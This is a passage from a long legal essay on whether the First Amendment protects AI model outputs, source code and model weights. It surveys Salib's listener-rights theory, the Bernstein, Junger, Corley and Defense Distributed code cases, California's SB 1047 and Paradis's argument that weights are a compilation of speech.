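Salib offers two accounts of what outputs are if they are nobody's speech. In one, they resemble the speech of a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may want to hear. He doesn't think it matters whether an AI can "really" speak. A model's output can contain a hypothesis or a political claim, and people benefit from reading it much as they do from reading a foreign academic.

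Salib's main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel*. The government had excluded Mandel under a statute aimed at people who advocated the doctrines of world communism. The Supreme Court didn't treat his words as the speech of the professors who had invited him, which left only their interest in hearing him. If Mandel had had First Amendment rights, the statute would have faced strict scrutiny at the very least. Instead, the government won without having to show a compelling interest or narrow tailoring. Drawing on this case, Salib would let the government regulate AI outputs if it has a legitimate, bona fide reason that isn't a pretext.

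Sunstein attributes the outcome of the case to immigration law. Salib answers with two other Supreme Court decisions. In one, *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the government tried to deport a foreign union organiser who had published communist literature. Because he already lived in the United States, the Court treated his words as protected and ruled for him. Since this case was also about immigration, Salib infers that the speaker's rights made the difference.

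In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule that let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The Court decided that prisoners had no right to such interviews, and it upheld the rule because press attention had turned some inmates into celebrities who caused disciplinary problems. It required the state to have a substantial reason for the rule, but not to tailor the rule narrowly.

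These cases don't quite prove the point. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that the *Bridges* Court was interpreting a statute to avoid a constitutional problem. The two men were also in different positions under immigration law, since Mandel was asking to enter the country and the organiser was fighting deportation. *Pell* concerned a prison, where judges also tend to defer to officials. A right to listen may well be weaker when the speaker has no rights, but these cases involve borders and prisons, whereas an AI law would affect what ordinary adults read at home.

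*Lamont*, the case about the *Peking Review*, is harder for Salib to explain, because the material was foreign propaganda and the American addressee won. Salib reads it as a case about privacy, since addressees had to return a postcard to receive the magazine, which forced political dissidents to identify themselves. Privacy was certainly part of the problem with the law, but the Court relied on the addressee's First Amendment rights. It would also be odd if the government couldn't require a postcard for a magazine but could ban the magazine for any legitimate reason.

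### Outputs as tools for speaking

On Salib's other account, outputs are tools. A writer might paste an essay into ChatGPT to correct the spelling, or ask it for possible titles. Salib also imagines a performance artist who comments on technology's control over people by wearing a hidden earpiece for a month and saying only what a language model tells her to. Her performance expresses her thoughts even though the words don't.

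Salib would judge restrictions on AI outputs by the test courts have long applied to laws that restrict a means of expression. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), protesters wanted to sleep in a public park to draw attention to homelessness, and the Supreme Court applied a form of intermediate scrutiny to the ban on camping. One requirement of the test is that people have ample other ways to communicate.

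Volokh and colleagues also call AI a tool for speaking, but they conclude that the First Amendment fully protects it, as it protects the internet. Salib rejects that conclusion. He thinks the essay a person posts online is her speech and gets full protection, whereas a model's suggestions only helped her write it.

### How he would judge particular laws

Both of his tests favour the government when outputs are dangerous. Preventing a chemical attack is at least as legitimate a purpose as keeping a Marxist out of the country, and a rule about nerve agents is politically neutral. So a regulator could penalise dangerous answers found in pre-release testing, even though no harm is imminent at that stage.

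For the case where outputs are tools, Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law that confined adult cinemas to certain parts of a city. The law identified the cinemas by the films they showed, but the city defended it as a way to prevent crime. Salib thinks the same reasoning covers a rule that evaluators apply by reading a model's answers, because the rule is meant to prevent deaths. He adds that regulators should concentrate on answers that go beyond education and give material help in making especially dangerous compounds, rather than forbid outputs about chemistry in general.

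A challenger would point out that the city wasn't worried that the films would teach anybody to commit a crime, whereas a recipe for a toxin is dangerous because of what the reader learns from it. If a court finds that difference important, *Renton* won't help much.

Salib expects laws against deceptive outputs to need more careful drafting. When a person makes a false statement, the Supreme Court usually requires some proof of fault before the law can punish it, because people who fear a lawsuit may also keep quiet about true things. He argues that this reason doesn't apply when the speaker has no rights, since the government may discourage that speaker as much as it likes. Lawmakers would still have to police facts rather than opinions. But a company that is liable for every false answer might also withhold true ones from its readers. The Supreme Court had the same concern about booksellers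 in *Smith v. California*, and Salib doesn't really address it here.

Salib has the most trouble with bigoted outputs. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a city can't single out racist "fighting words" for punishment, even though fighting words in general are unprotected. It is unclear whether the same rule applies to a speaker without rights. The statute in *Kleindienst* singled out a viewpoint, but the prison rule in *Pell* didn't, and Salib concedes that Sunstein's narrow reading of *Kleindienst* is most plausible on this point. He finds more support in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Court upheld heavier sentences for hate crimes because a beating is conduct, not speech. Even so, he advises cautious regulators to write general rules, such as a ban on all threats, which would cover racist ones.

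Salib's uncertainty matters beyond bigotry, because Sunstein's main fear was a law that stops AI from criticising the president. Salib calls viewpoint-based restrictions especially pernicious even when only listeners have rights, and the government would struggle to show a legitimate reason for banning criticism. But he can't say that his listening test always rules out viewpoint discrimination, because the case the test comes from allowed such discrimination.

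### Other ways to the same conclusion

In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, two lawyers in California, reach a similar result by arguing that speech requires a speaker who can identify what he is saying at the moment he says it. As part of their evidence, they cite dictionaries from the time of the First Amendment, which defined speech as the outward expression of something already in the speaker's mind. They also point out that people then communicated by talking, writing by hand or printing, and couldn't do any of these without knowing their own words. A company whose model is answering thousands of people doesn't know what it is telling them. Austin and Levy say that protecting such output would, for the first time, protect speech that the speaker doesn't know he has made.

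They apply their test to machine learning in general, including the algorithms behind search engines and social media, so a company could lose its First Amendment claim to a ranking that its software had learned to produce. The test might also deny protection to some human art. If a composer has the performer roll dice to choose the notes, nobody knows what the music will be until it is played, though a court could perhaps treat the composer's instructions as the speech.

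In *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'* (2026), Dylan Moses suggests a simpler test, which would deny protection to machine output at the moment of generation because it isn't human. This avoids any inquiry into what the speaker knew. But he says that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech unless it had some connection to a user or a receiver, and nearly every chatbot answer has a reader. So his test rules out protecting the output as the machine's own speech, but the output could still be protected on the basis of the reader's rights.

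*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) sets the most demanding test. David Atkinson teaches at a business school in Texas, and his co-authors are researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, that only a sentient and self-aware speaker can have one, and that the speaker must also be human. They start from the black armbands that students wore to protest against the Vietnam War, which the Supreme Court protected in 1969. In their view, the armbands were speech because the students meant something by them, while the same cloth on the floor of a garment factory is waste that the government can make the factory throw away.

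These scholars acknowledge that their view also denies First Amendment protection to things other than AI outputs. A smoke detector, a doorbell and a school bell all convey information that people understand, but nobody has a First Amendment right to hear them. Even if a parrot knows what it is saying, the state can stop people from listening to it. And if a city removed a rock from a park, a person who found profound meaning in its shape could not object on free speech grounds.

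Part of Atkinson and colleagues' argument depends on claims about what models can't do, such as that generative AI has no theory of mind, can't make significant innovations and can't learn meaning. Such claims were already in dispute in 2024, when Salib cited tests in which models solved problems that weren't in their training data. Atkinson and colleagues' evidence is mostly from 2020 to 2024, and companies have since replaced the models it describes. The legal argument would be stronger without these claims, because a system can be very capable and still not be a human being who intends to say something.

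In a 2024 article on AI and defamation, Dan Burk, who compared AI text to patterns in clouds, described the output of language models as "asemic", or writing without meaning. Atkinson and colleagues quote his conclusion that "essentially all the meaning in the text must be supplied by the reader". Both the user and the company cause the text to appear, but neither creates it. On this reasoning, a sentence someone forms by pulling words out of a hat without looking isn't speech either.

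Burk's argument also has a drawback for people harmed by chatbots. He says that the machine is not a speaker under tort law, which covers defamation, and that its developer probably isn't one either. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls an embezzler might then have to sue over a defective product instead of defamation, because legally nobody would have made a statement about her.

Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* reports a more philosophical version of the argument, from the constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis. He traces rights to consciousness and moral agency, as he thinks the Declaration of Independence does. That is a reason to deny rights to an AI, but most authors who want to protect outputs already agree that AI has none.

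### Does speech need a speaker?

The usual reply to all of these arguments is that the First Amendment also protects readers, whose interest in a text is the same whoever wrote it. Daniel Lyons calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest" in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, a 2026 post for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that courts have protected recipes, instruction manuals and even wordless acts such as burning a flag, so it would be strange to leave out words that answer a person's question.

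The comparison with flag burning doesn't help him as much as he suggests. Under the Spence test, an act is expressive only if the person intends to convey a particular message, and the no-speech scholars say AI outputs lack that intention. People also wrote the recipes and the manuals. History does give him some support, though. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* cites the scholar Jennifer Petersen, who found that the legal idea of speech changed with silent film, radio and computer code, as courts each time paid more attention to the message and less to the person behind it.

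Scholars who hold that AI outputs are nobody's speech disagree about whether readers have a right to receive them. Salib accepts that readers have rights but argues that those rights are weak. Atkinson and colleagues say that without speech, there is nothing anyone could have a right to hear. They compare claiming a right to the best writing tools to a sculptor claiming a right to a machine gun because it makes interesting marks in marble.

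Yet they reject rational basis review for outputs because they think the government could pass it too easily. They would instead apply "a weak version of intermediate scrutiny", because people use outputs when they write and speak. Salib reaches a similar position when he treats outputs as tools. Even under the strictest no-speech theory, then, a company would still have an argument to make in court. They add that a government trying to silence certain ideas would face other obstacles, such as the guarantee of due process.

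### When a person adopts the words

A user can also make an output her own speech. If Amber learns Betty's haiku and chants it in the street, the chant is Amber's speech. Salib accepts this, and says the same of someone who asks a model for a political slogan, likes it and posts it. He also thinks that when a researcher asks a model to draft the missing section of a paper, the draft becomes her speech only when she puts it in the paper, because until then she might reject it.

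He concludes that a safety law can restrict what a model produces without restricting what people do with the results. He compares this to leaks, where the government regulates a newspaper's speech if it tries to stop the paper from printing a secret, but not if it punishes the official who leaked it, even though the paper then has less to print. The analogy works best for a narrow rule. Under such a rule, a user who can't get instructions for a nerve agent can still get help with a slogan. If a law removes the model altogether, she loses all the words she might have adopted, and her claim to the model as a tool for speaking becomes much stronger.

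### Who has to prove that a person wrote it?

Becca Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raises a practical objection in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026). She points out that if the First Amendment protects a person's words but not a machine's, somebody has to tell them apart, and the words themselves rarely show who wrote them.

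Suppose a state requires a label on election messages that a machine wrote, but not on identical messages that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still writing and posting its own messages. It isn't clear whether the volunteer has adopted a post she has never seen. If the law presumes in doubtful cases that a post is a machine's, people will have to prove that they wrote or adopted their own messages.

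Branum finds that none of the available tools can establish whether a person stands behind an AI output. Software that claims to detect AI writing is unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, and researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. A digital record attached to a file can show that somebody used an AI tool, but not whether a person stands behind the result. Verifying people, for example by scanning their irises, proves only that a real person controls the account, and that person can still post text written entirely by a model.

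She expects platforms and governments to verify people anyway, because they can. Such checks would threaten anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court protected in *Talley v. California* (1960) and *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). They would also create records that can leak. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, disclosed a breach that may have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents. The government could defend the checks by citing *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court treated the burden that age verification puts on adults as incidental to keeping minors away from material they had no right to see. If machine text has no protection, a state could likewise call identity checks for everyone who posts online a side effect of regulating machines.

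This is a serious objection to laws about what circulates online, but it is much weaker against the bioweapon rule, because the evaluators run the model themselves and know where the answers came from. Branum acknowledges that a law regulating a known chatbot provider doesn't have to establish whether an unknown speaker is human. She also accepts that a court could usually work out who wrote what in a single lawsuit, after seeing the prompts and the edits. She prefers to ask whose rights a particular law burdens. A federal judge has already done this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* by letting a chatbot company assert its users' right to receive outputs.

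### Can developers predict what a model will say?

Salib's argument about developers depends on his 2024 claim that people can neither specify nor predict a model's outputs in any detail, because training produces the weights and nobody can read them. Developers have since put more of their intentions in writing. OpenAI's published Model Spec and Anthropic's published constitution describe at length how each company's models should behave, and the companies use such documents in training.

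That weakens part of the premise. A developer that has written a rule about medical advice or political questions, and trained a model to follow it, can predict roughly how the model will handle those subjects, and it has a plausible claim that the approach reflects its own views. But it still can't predict the words, and it has no message about the rootworm. Salib can also answer with his comparison to children, since parents who write down the family rules aren't speaking whenever a child obeys them. In a footnote, he imagines a computer that is an exact copy of a person's brain. Even then, he thinks it at least plausible to treat the computer and the person as two speakers.

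The other theories would treat a written specification differently. It would make little difference to Austin and Levy's argument, because a company that knows its model's general approach still doesn't know what the model is telling a particular user. It is a bigger problem for Atkinson and colleagues, who say that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model towards a particular output, but that a minor filter isn't enough. They don't say how much direction would be enough, and a detailed specification is surely more than a minor filter.

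A developer's written rules for its model may help the government defend a safety law, though. Those rules will normally tell the model to refuse to explain how to make a pathogen. If a user tricks the model into explaining it anyway, the company can hardly claim that the answer was its message, since it trained the model not to give that answer. It has a much better claim that the refusal was its message. On this reasoning, a law against dangerous answers would be easier to defend than a law requiring a model to answer questions its developer wanted it to decline.

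## Does the First Amendment protect publishing source code and model weights?

Some safety laws would restrict the files that make up an AI system rather than its outputs. Anyone challenging such a law would argue that publishing a file is speech, and would probably begin with three federal appeals court decisions about computer code from 1999 to 2001. The courts' holdings were narrower than the common summary, "code is speech".

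### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the federal government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, called Snuffle, along with a paper explaining it and the source code of a program that used it. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page by EFF, the digital rights group that represented him, the rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and get a licence. The State Department refused him permission to publish the paper or the code.

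In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the First Amendment therefore covered his code even though a computer could also run it, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

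A computer can't run source code of this kind directly. Another program first translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that people rarely read. The trial court had thought that object code was speech too. Judge Krause points out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a decision about files for printing guns, that the Ninth Circuit panel gave no opinion on this because it had no evidence that people used object code to express anything. Mark and Scher, who would protect algorithms but not weights, go too far when they cite the Ninth Circuit's decision as a ruling against object code.

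The dissenting judge argued that source code is often not expressive, and called encryption source code "a building tool". Judge Bright joined the majority, but the legal website Internet Library reports that he saw merit in the dissent's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

A few months later, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. So the most famous decision for "code is speech" has no legal force, even in California, where most of the large AI companies are based.

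In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming, without asking how people actually used the code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It thought that what the code does should matter at the next step, when a court decides whether the government may restrict it, and it chose intermediate scrutiny for that step. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

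### The DVD case

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Eric Corley had posted its source and object code online, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit ruled against Corley, although it agreed with him that code is speech when it conveys information to a person, even if only a programmer can understand it.

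The court reasoned that the copyright law applied to the program because the program could decrypt a DVD, and that this capability wasn't speech. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, even though it also stopped Corley from showing other programmers how the decryption worked. The court upheld it.

The Second Circuit also thought it mattered who receives the code. Its earlier decision in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned software that gave customers trading instructions they were meant to follow without thinking. Building on that case, the *Corley* court said that commands to a computer are never protected speech, but that a program's communications to its user sometimes are, and code that one programmer shows another may be.

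None of the three cases left a binding decision that struck down a restriction on code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, the Sixth Circuit never applied its test, and the Second Circuit upheld the restriction. The cases do support the more modest claim that a file can be speech even though a computer can run it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) treats that claim as correct but by now banal.

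### Kerr's padlock

Orin Kerr, a law professor, criticised *Junger* soon after the Sixth Circuit decided it. He argued that the court's reasoning would make everything an expressive means of exchanging ideas. The best way to explain how a new padlock works is to let someone take one apart, so the padlock would count as expressive. Robbing a bank would count too, because it is an effective way to teach somebody how to rob one.

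Kerr argues that nearly any object or act conveys information about itself, so conveying such information isn't enough to bring it under the First Amendment. His padlock example doesn't quite defeat the argument for protecting source code, because programmers also use code to communicate with each other. They add comments and choose names that will help a reader, and cryptographers publish code in journals. But the example shows why a court needs some evidence that people use a particular file to communicate.

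### Files for printing guns

A federal appeals court adopted much of Kerr's reasoning in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator that has no serial number. The Cato Institute's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State* describes the company's earlier fight with the federal government, which treated posting these files as an arms export. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions for programming a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed sued, together with a gun rights group whose members wanted the files.

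The Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, ruled unanimously for the state. Krause's opinion accepts that the First Amendment can cover code but refuses to assume that it does. A person who relies on the amendment has to show that the use of the code that the law restricts involves communicating ideas. Courts should look at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
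- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music. She reasoned that a score has no purely functional use, because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She gave the example of laws against distributing computer viruses and ransomware, which don't violate the First Amendment just because somebody wrote the code.

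The company also argued that its files were information, and that the Supreme Court had described the creation and dissemination of information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). An AI company could make the same argument about weights. In *Sorrell*, the Court struck down a law that stopped pharmacies from selling data about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. Krause replied that the Court's description of information as speech wasn't part of the holding, because the Court had assumed for argument's sake that the data was a mere commodity and had objected to the law for suppressing marketing messages the state disliked.

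She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts. The court that ruled for the mushroom encyclopedia's publisher had distinguished such charts from the book, calling them technical tools like a compass. This comparison is of limited help to a state, because the chart cases were about who pays when a faulty chart causes a crash. A court could hold a publisher liable for a chart that leaves out a mountain without letting the government ban accurate charts.

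Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because its complaint lacked detail. The company listed types of file and claimed that all of them expressed technical, scientific, artistic and political matter. The judges couldn't tell which files would program a printer, or what ideas they conveyed. One was a text file about federal gun law, and the New Jersey statute didn't restrict files of that kind. The company had declined the trial court's invitation to add details. So the Third Circuit never decided whether the Liberator files are speech, or how strictly to review the law if they are.

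Commentators therefore disagree about who really won. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a comment in a Richmond law journal, calls the ruling a new test and a new obstacle. Everytown Law, which supported New Jersey in court, published *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). That title goes further than the holding, because another company could still win with a more detailed complaint.

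Such complaints may be hard to write. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported that CTRLPew, a Florida company that distributes designs for 3D-printed guns, went to court in February 2026 after California sued it. Within weeks, a federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's five considerations and refused the company temporary protection because the company hadn't given enough facts to apply them.

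Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. In the company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Speech that incites a riot also has practical effects, they point out, but courts still treat it as speech and then ask whether the government may punish it. They would treat code the same way. They add that the Third Circuit's new test could force a plaintiff to supply something like expert testimony before a case has properly begun.

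*Junger* supports their argument that the appeals courts are divided, since Krause openly rejected that court's reasoning. They also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which another appeals court said that every circuit to consider the question had treated code as speech. *Green* is weaker support because the government hadn't disputed the point.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), but the Supreme Court asked it to, and the state filed its brief on 25 November 2026, according to the Court's docket. By early December the Court hadn't said whether it would hear the case. It could do so without deciding anything about code, because the petition raises a separate dispute over whether the suit belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

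### Are weights more like source code or object code?

The argument about AI weights began before the Third Circuit ruled. In early 2024, a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on models whose weights are widely available, and news reports suggested that the department might put export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla led a comment that many civil society groups and academics signed. According to Rozenshtein, the comment cited the source code cases and warned that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. It also warned that such controls could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue.

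Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, replied that the comment's analogy fails for two reasons. First, people don't generally use weights to tell each other things. They load them into a computer to run the model. Second, weights are unsuitable for human communication even if somebody wanted to use them that way. He shows the source code for a tiny model beside a list of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer couldn't say what the numbers mean.

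Rozenshtein thinks that code is speech only when its expressive function outweighs its functional role. His test is stricter than the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, which protected Snuffle's source code without addressing how functional code must be to lose protection. He admits that no clear line separates speech from non-speech, but he is confident that model weights are not speech.

Rozenshtein also says that courts have wisely avoided treating object code as protected expression. This is doubtful, because Krause reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment protects object code when one programmer passes it to another. That reading helps AI companies, since object code is the older kind of file that most resembles weights. But the *Corley* court relied on the idea that a trained person could get information from the code, and Rozenshtein can reply that no amount of training lets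 someone read a list of a billion weights.

Rozenshtein considers whether weights might be protected as scientific data. Like weights, the raw record of an earthquake or a DNA sequence means little to someone reading it, and weights are in a sense a compressed version of the text used in training. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not as a description of the world. That seems right for a company's chatbot, but less obviously right for a researcher who publishes weights so that others can check her results.

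He concedes that a ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, just as a government couldn't ban the sale of a video game even though the object code on the disc isn't itself speech. But he thinks most users don't need the weights, because they use models such as ChatGPT through a company's website. He also accepts that the First Amendment would apply if somebody posted weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. A ban would then have to pass the O'Brien test, but it could still do so, as the law against burning draft cards did.

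The concession about users could matter a lot. If courts decide that people have a right to read what a model writes, a law that removes the model infringes that right even if no one can read the weights. Pointing users to a website works only while some company offers a comparable model that way, and it works poorly for people who need the file itself, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

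### California's SB 1047

In Lawfare's 2024 article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Rozenshtein and another legal scholar, Doni Bloomfield, then applied this reasoning to an actual bill, California's SB 1047. The bill would have covered developers of models that were trained with very large amounts of computing power or had equivalent capabilities. A developer would have had to take precautions against dangerous uses unless it could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. The article acknowledges that a developer probably couldn't take adequate precautions after releasing the weights to everyone, so the bill would have prevented some open releases.

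The three scholars disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, but they all thought the First Amendment objection was weak. No human writes a model's weights or can read them. Publishing them therefore nearly always fails both parts of the Spence test, because nobody intends the numbers to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at them would understand one. The bill also restricted weights because of what they enable people to do, and the scholars say that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. Of the three appeals discussed above, though, only *Corley* upheld one.

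The scholars compare California's bill to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison is strongest when the danger is real and the rule is closely aimed at it. The scholars say California would go too far if it rejected every safety certificate without reading it, or set a standard it knew nobody could meet. But they don't think a rule is unconstitutional merely because a company has to shelve a model that keeps failing a genuine safety test.

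Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no court ruled on these arguments.

### Are weights a compilation of speech?

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, had answered them two months before the veto. His paper, *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), argues that both sides are wrong to call everything "code". An AI system contains algorithms, which are instructions a computer carries out, and weights, which are data the instructions work on.

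Paradis thinks algorithms get the weaker protection. They tell a computer how to do something, and courts have generally applied the *O'Brien* test to laws against spreading instructions, for example on evading tax or making illegal drugs. He argues that the weights of a language model deserve more protection because people made them out of speech. The training data consists of books, articles and conversations, and developers make many subtle decisions about what to include and how much to emphasize it. Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. If the texts are speech and selecting them is speech, he argues, the model shouldn't get less protection than the texts and their selection do together.

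He limits this argument to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein folding or moves in the game of Go has only whatever protection scientific data has.

Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, yet a law against a recorded speech doesn't become constitutional because the recording needs a machine to play it. He adds that courts also protect music and nonsense, which have no meaning a listener could put into words. He also thinks a model has a point of view, because one trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

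This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unreadability alone settles the matter. But a CD plays back the song somebody recorded on it, while a model's weights produce new text, apart from training passages the model has memorised. Paradis admits that models abstract their data far more than a recording does, but says existing doctrine gives no reason why this should matter. Salib would probably say it matters a great deal, because he thinks playing a CD reveals a message from a person and running a model doesn't.

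The comparison with an edited compilation has a similar problem. Unlike a newspaper's readers, who see the articles its editors chose, a model's users never see the training data its developer chose. The Fox News example is persuasive because the choice of data shows in nearly every answer. The developer's point of view would be harder to find in a model trained on most of the public internet, though later training might add one.

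Paradis also moves rather quickly from "pure speech" to strict scrutiny. He says a law on the size of language models would have to pass that test, as would a law on image resolution or the tone of a piece of music. But a rule that applies to every model above a certain size seems closer to a volume limit at a concert, which is content-neutral. So even a court that accepted his account of weights might apply only intermediate scrutiny, unless the law singled out models for what they had learned.

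He accepts that some safety regulation could survive under his view. He notes that courts have sometimes upheld national security laws under strict scrutiny, and that lawmakers could still regulate algorithms or prohibit AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

### One model in three forms

Suppose a university biologist trains a small language model on published papers about viruses, and a state wants to stop her from sharing it because it is too good at explaining how to make a virus more contagious. She could share the model in three forms.

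The biologist might post the training script, a few hundred lines of Python that select the papers, set up the network and adjust the weights. Her colleagues can read it to learn what she did. Rozenshtein considers this the easy case for First Amendment coverage, because scientists use source code to explain their work. Under *Corley*, the state could still restrict the script for what it does when run, if the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Paradis would probably apply the same test, because he treats algorithms as instructions, so the two scholars more or less agree here. The biologist would have a further objection if the state made her get a licence before publishing.

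She might instead post the file of weights. Rozenshtein would say that the First Amendment generally doesn't cover this, since the file's function is to run the model and her colleagues can't read it. Paradis would say that the file is a compilation of scientific writing that she selected, so the state has to pass strict scrutiny to restrict it. Rozenshtein therefore gives the weights less protection than the script, and Paradis gives them more. If she had trained the model on gene sequences instead of papers, Paradis's main argument would no longer apply, even if the model were just as dangerous.

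Under the Third Circuit's approach, the result would depend on what the person or company publishing the weights could prove. A researcher who published them with an article so that other scientists could test her claims could point to a real exchange between researchers. A company that posted the same file so that customers could install it would have less evidence of such an exchange.

Or she might keep both files on her own computer and let people question the model through a website. She then publishes no code or weights, and the dispute is mainly about the model's answers. Rozenshtein's concession about users matters here, because if the state also closed the website, he could no longer say that people have another way to use the model. Paradis calls the protection of inputs and outputs a mostly theoretical question. But he would still apply strict scrutiny to a law that limited the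 size of the language model behind the website, because he thinks the law would restrict her compilation even if no one ever downloaded it.

### What if people learn to read weights?

The claim that no one can read weights dates from 2024, when Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin understanding one medium-sized model. Researchers have since made progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that it identified Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin.

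This weakens the claim that weights are wholly opaque, but only slightly. The researchers ran the model and analysed its internal activity with special software, which is very different from reading a file. Rozenshtein had already allowed for this, saying that people can't understand models without running them or using sophisticated computational analysis.

Better tools for interpreting weights wouldn't necessarily change the legal answer. The Spence test requires someone who intends to convey something, and software would still have set the weights. People can learn a great deal from an object that carries no message, as a geologist does from a rock. Kerr's padlock example raises the same problem, because a locksmith who takes the padlock apart learns only how that padlock works.

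Progress in understanding how models work could, however, help some researchers claim First Amendment coverage. If scientists began publishing weights to show each other particular mechanisms, they would be using them much as cryptographers used source code in the 1990s. The *Bernstein* panel relied on evidence of that kind, and courts could also consider it under the Third Circuit's test. Such evidence might win coverage for an article with a model attached, but a company that released the same file as a product would still have to show that its own release was covered.

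If evaluators could find dangerous knowledge directly in a model's weights, they wouldn't need to read its answers, as Salib thinks they must now, and a safety law might look more like an ordinary product inspection. But a challenger could then argue that the state was searching a file for forbidden ideas, and that claim would be harder to deny once people could read what the weights contain.

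## Is a developer's shaping of a model its own expression?

A company that challenges a safety law could argue that its own decisions in building the model are speech, whether or not the model's outputs or files are. People at the company choose which texts to train on, write rules for the model's behaviour, rate its answers and decide which requests it should refuse. A newspaper editor similarly decides which articles to run and which letters to leave out, and the First Amendment protects those decisions even when other people wrote every word in the paper.

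### Platforms as editors

The Supreme Court has protected editorial judgment outside newspapers too, including a cable company's choice of channels and a parade organiser's choice of who may march. But it hasn't protected every decision to exclude people. Bangert (2025), in *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, gives the examples of excluding military recruiters from a campus job fair and solicitors from a private shopping mall.

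In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a trade group challenged two state laws on social media moderation. Florida had barred large platforms from most moderation of news organisations and of posts by or about political candidates. Texas had barred them from restricting posts because of their viewpoint. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the major platforms act much like editors when they curate their feeds, because they combine many people's posts into a "distinctive expressive offering". She added that a state has no valid interest in changing the balance of speech that a platform has chosen. Goldman (2024) called her opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online".

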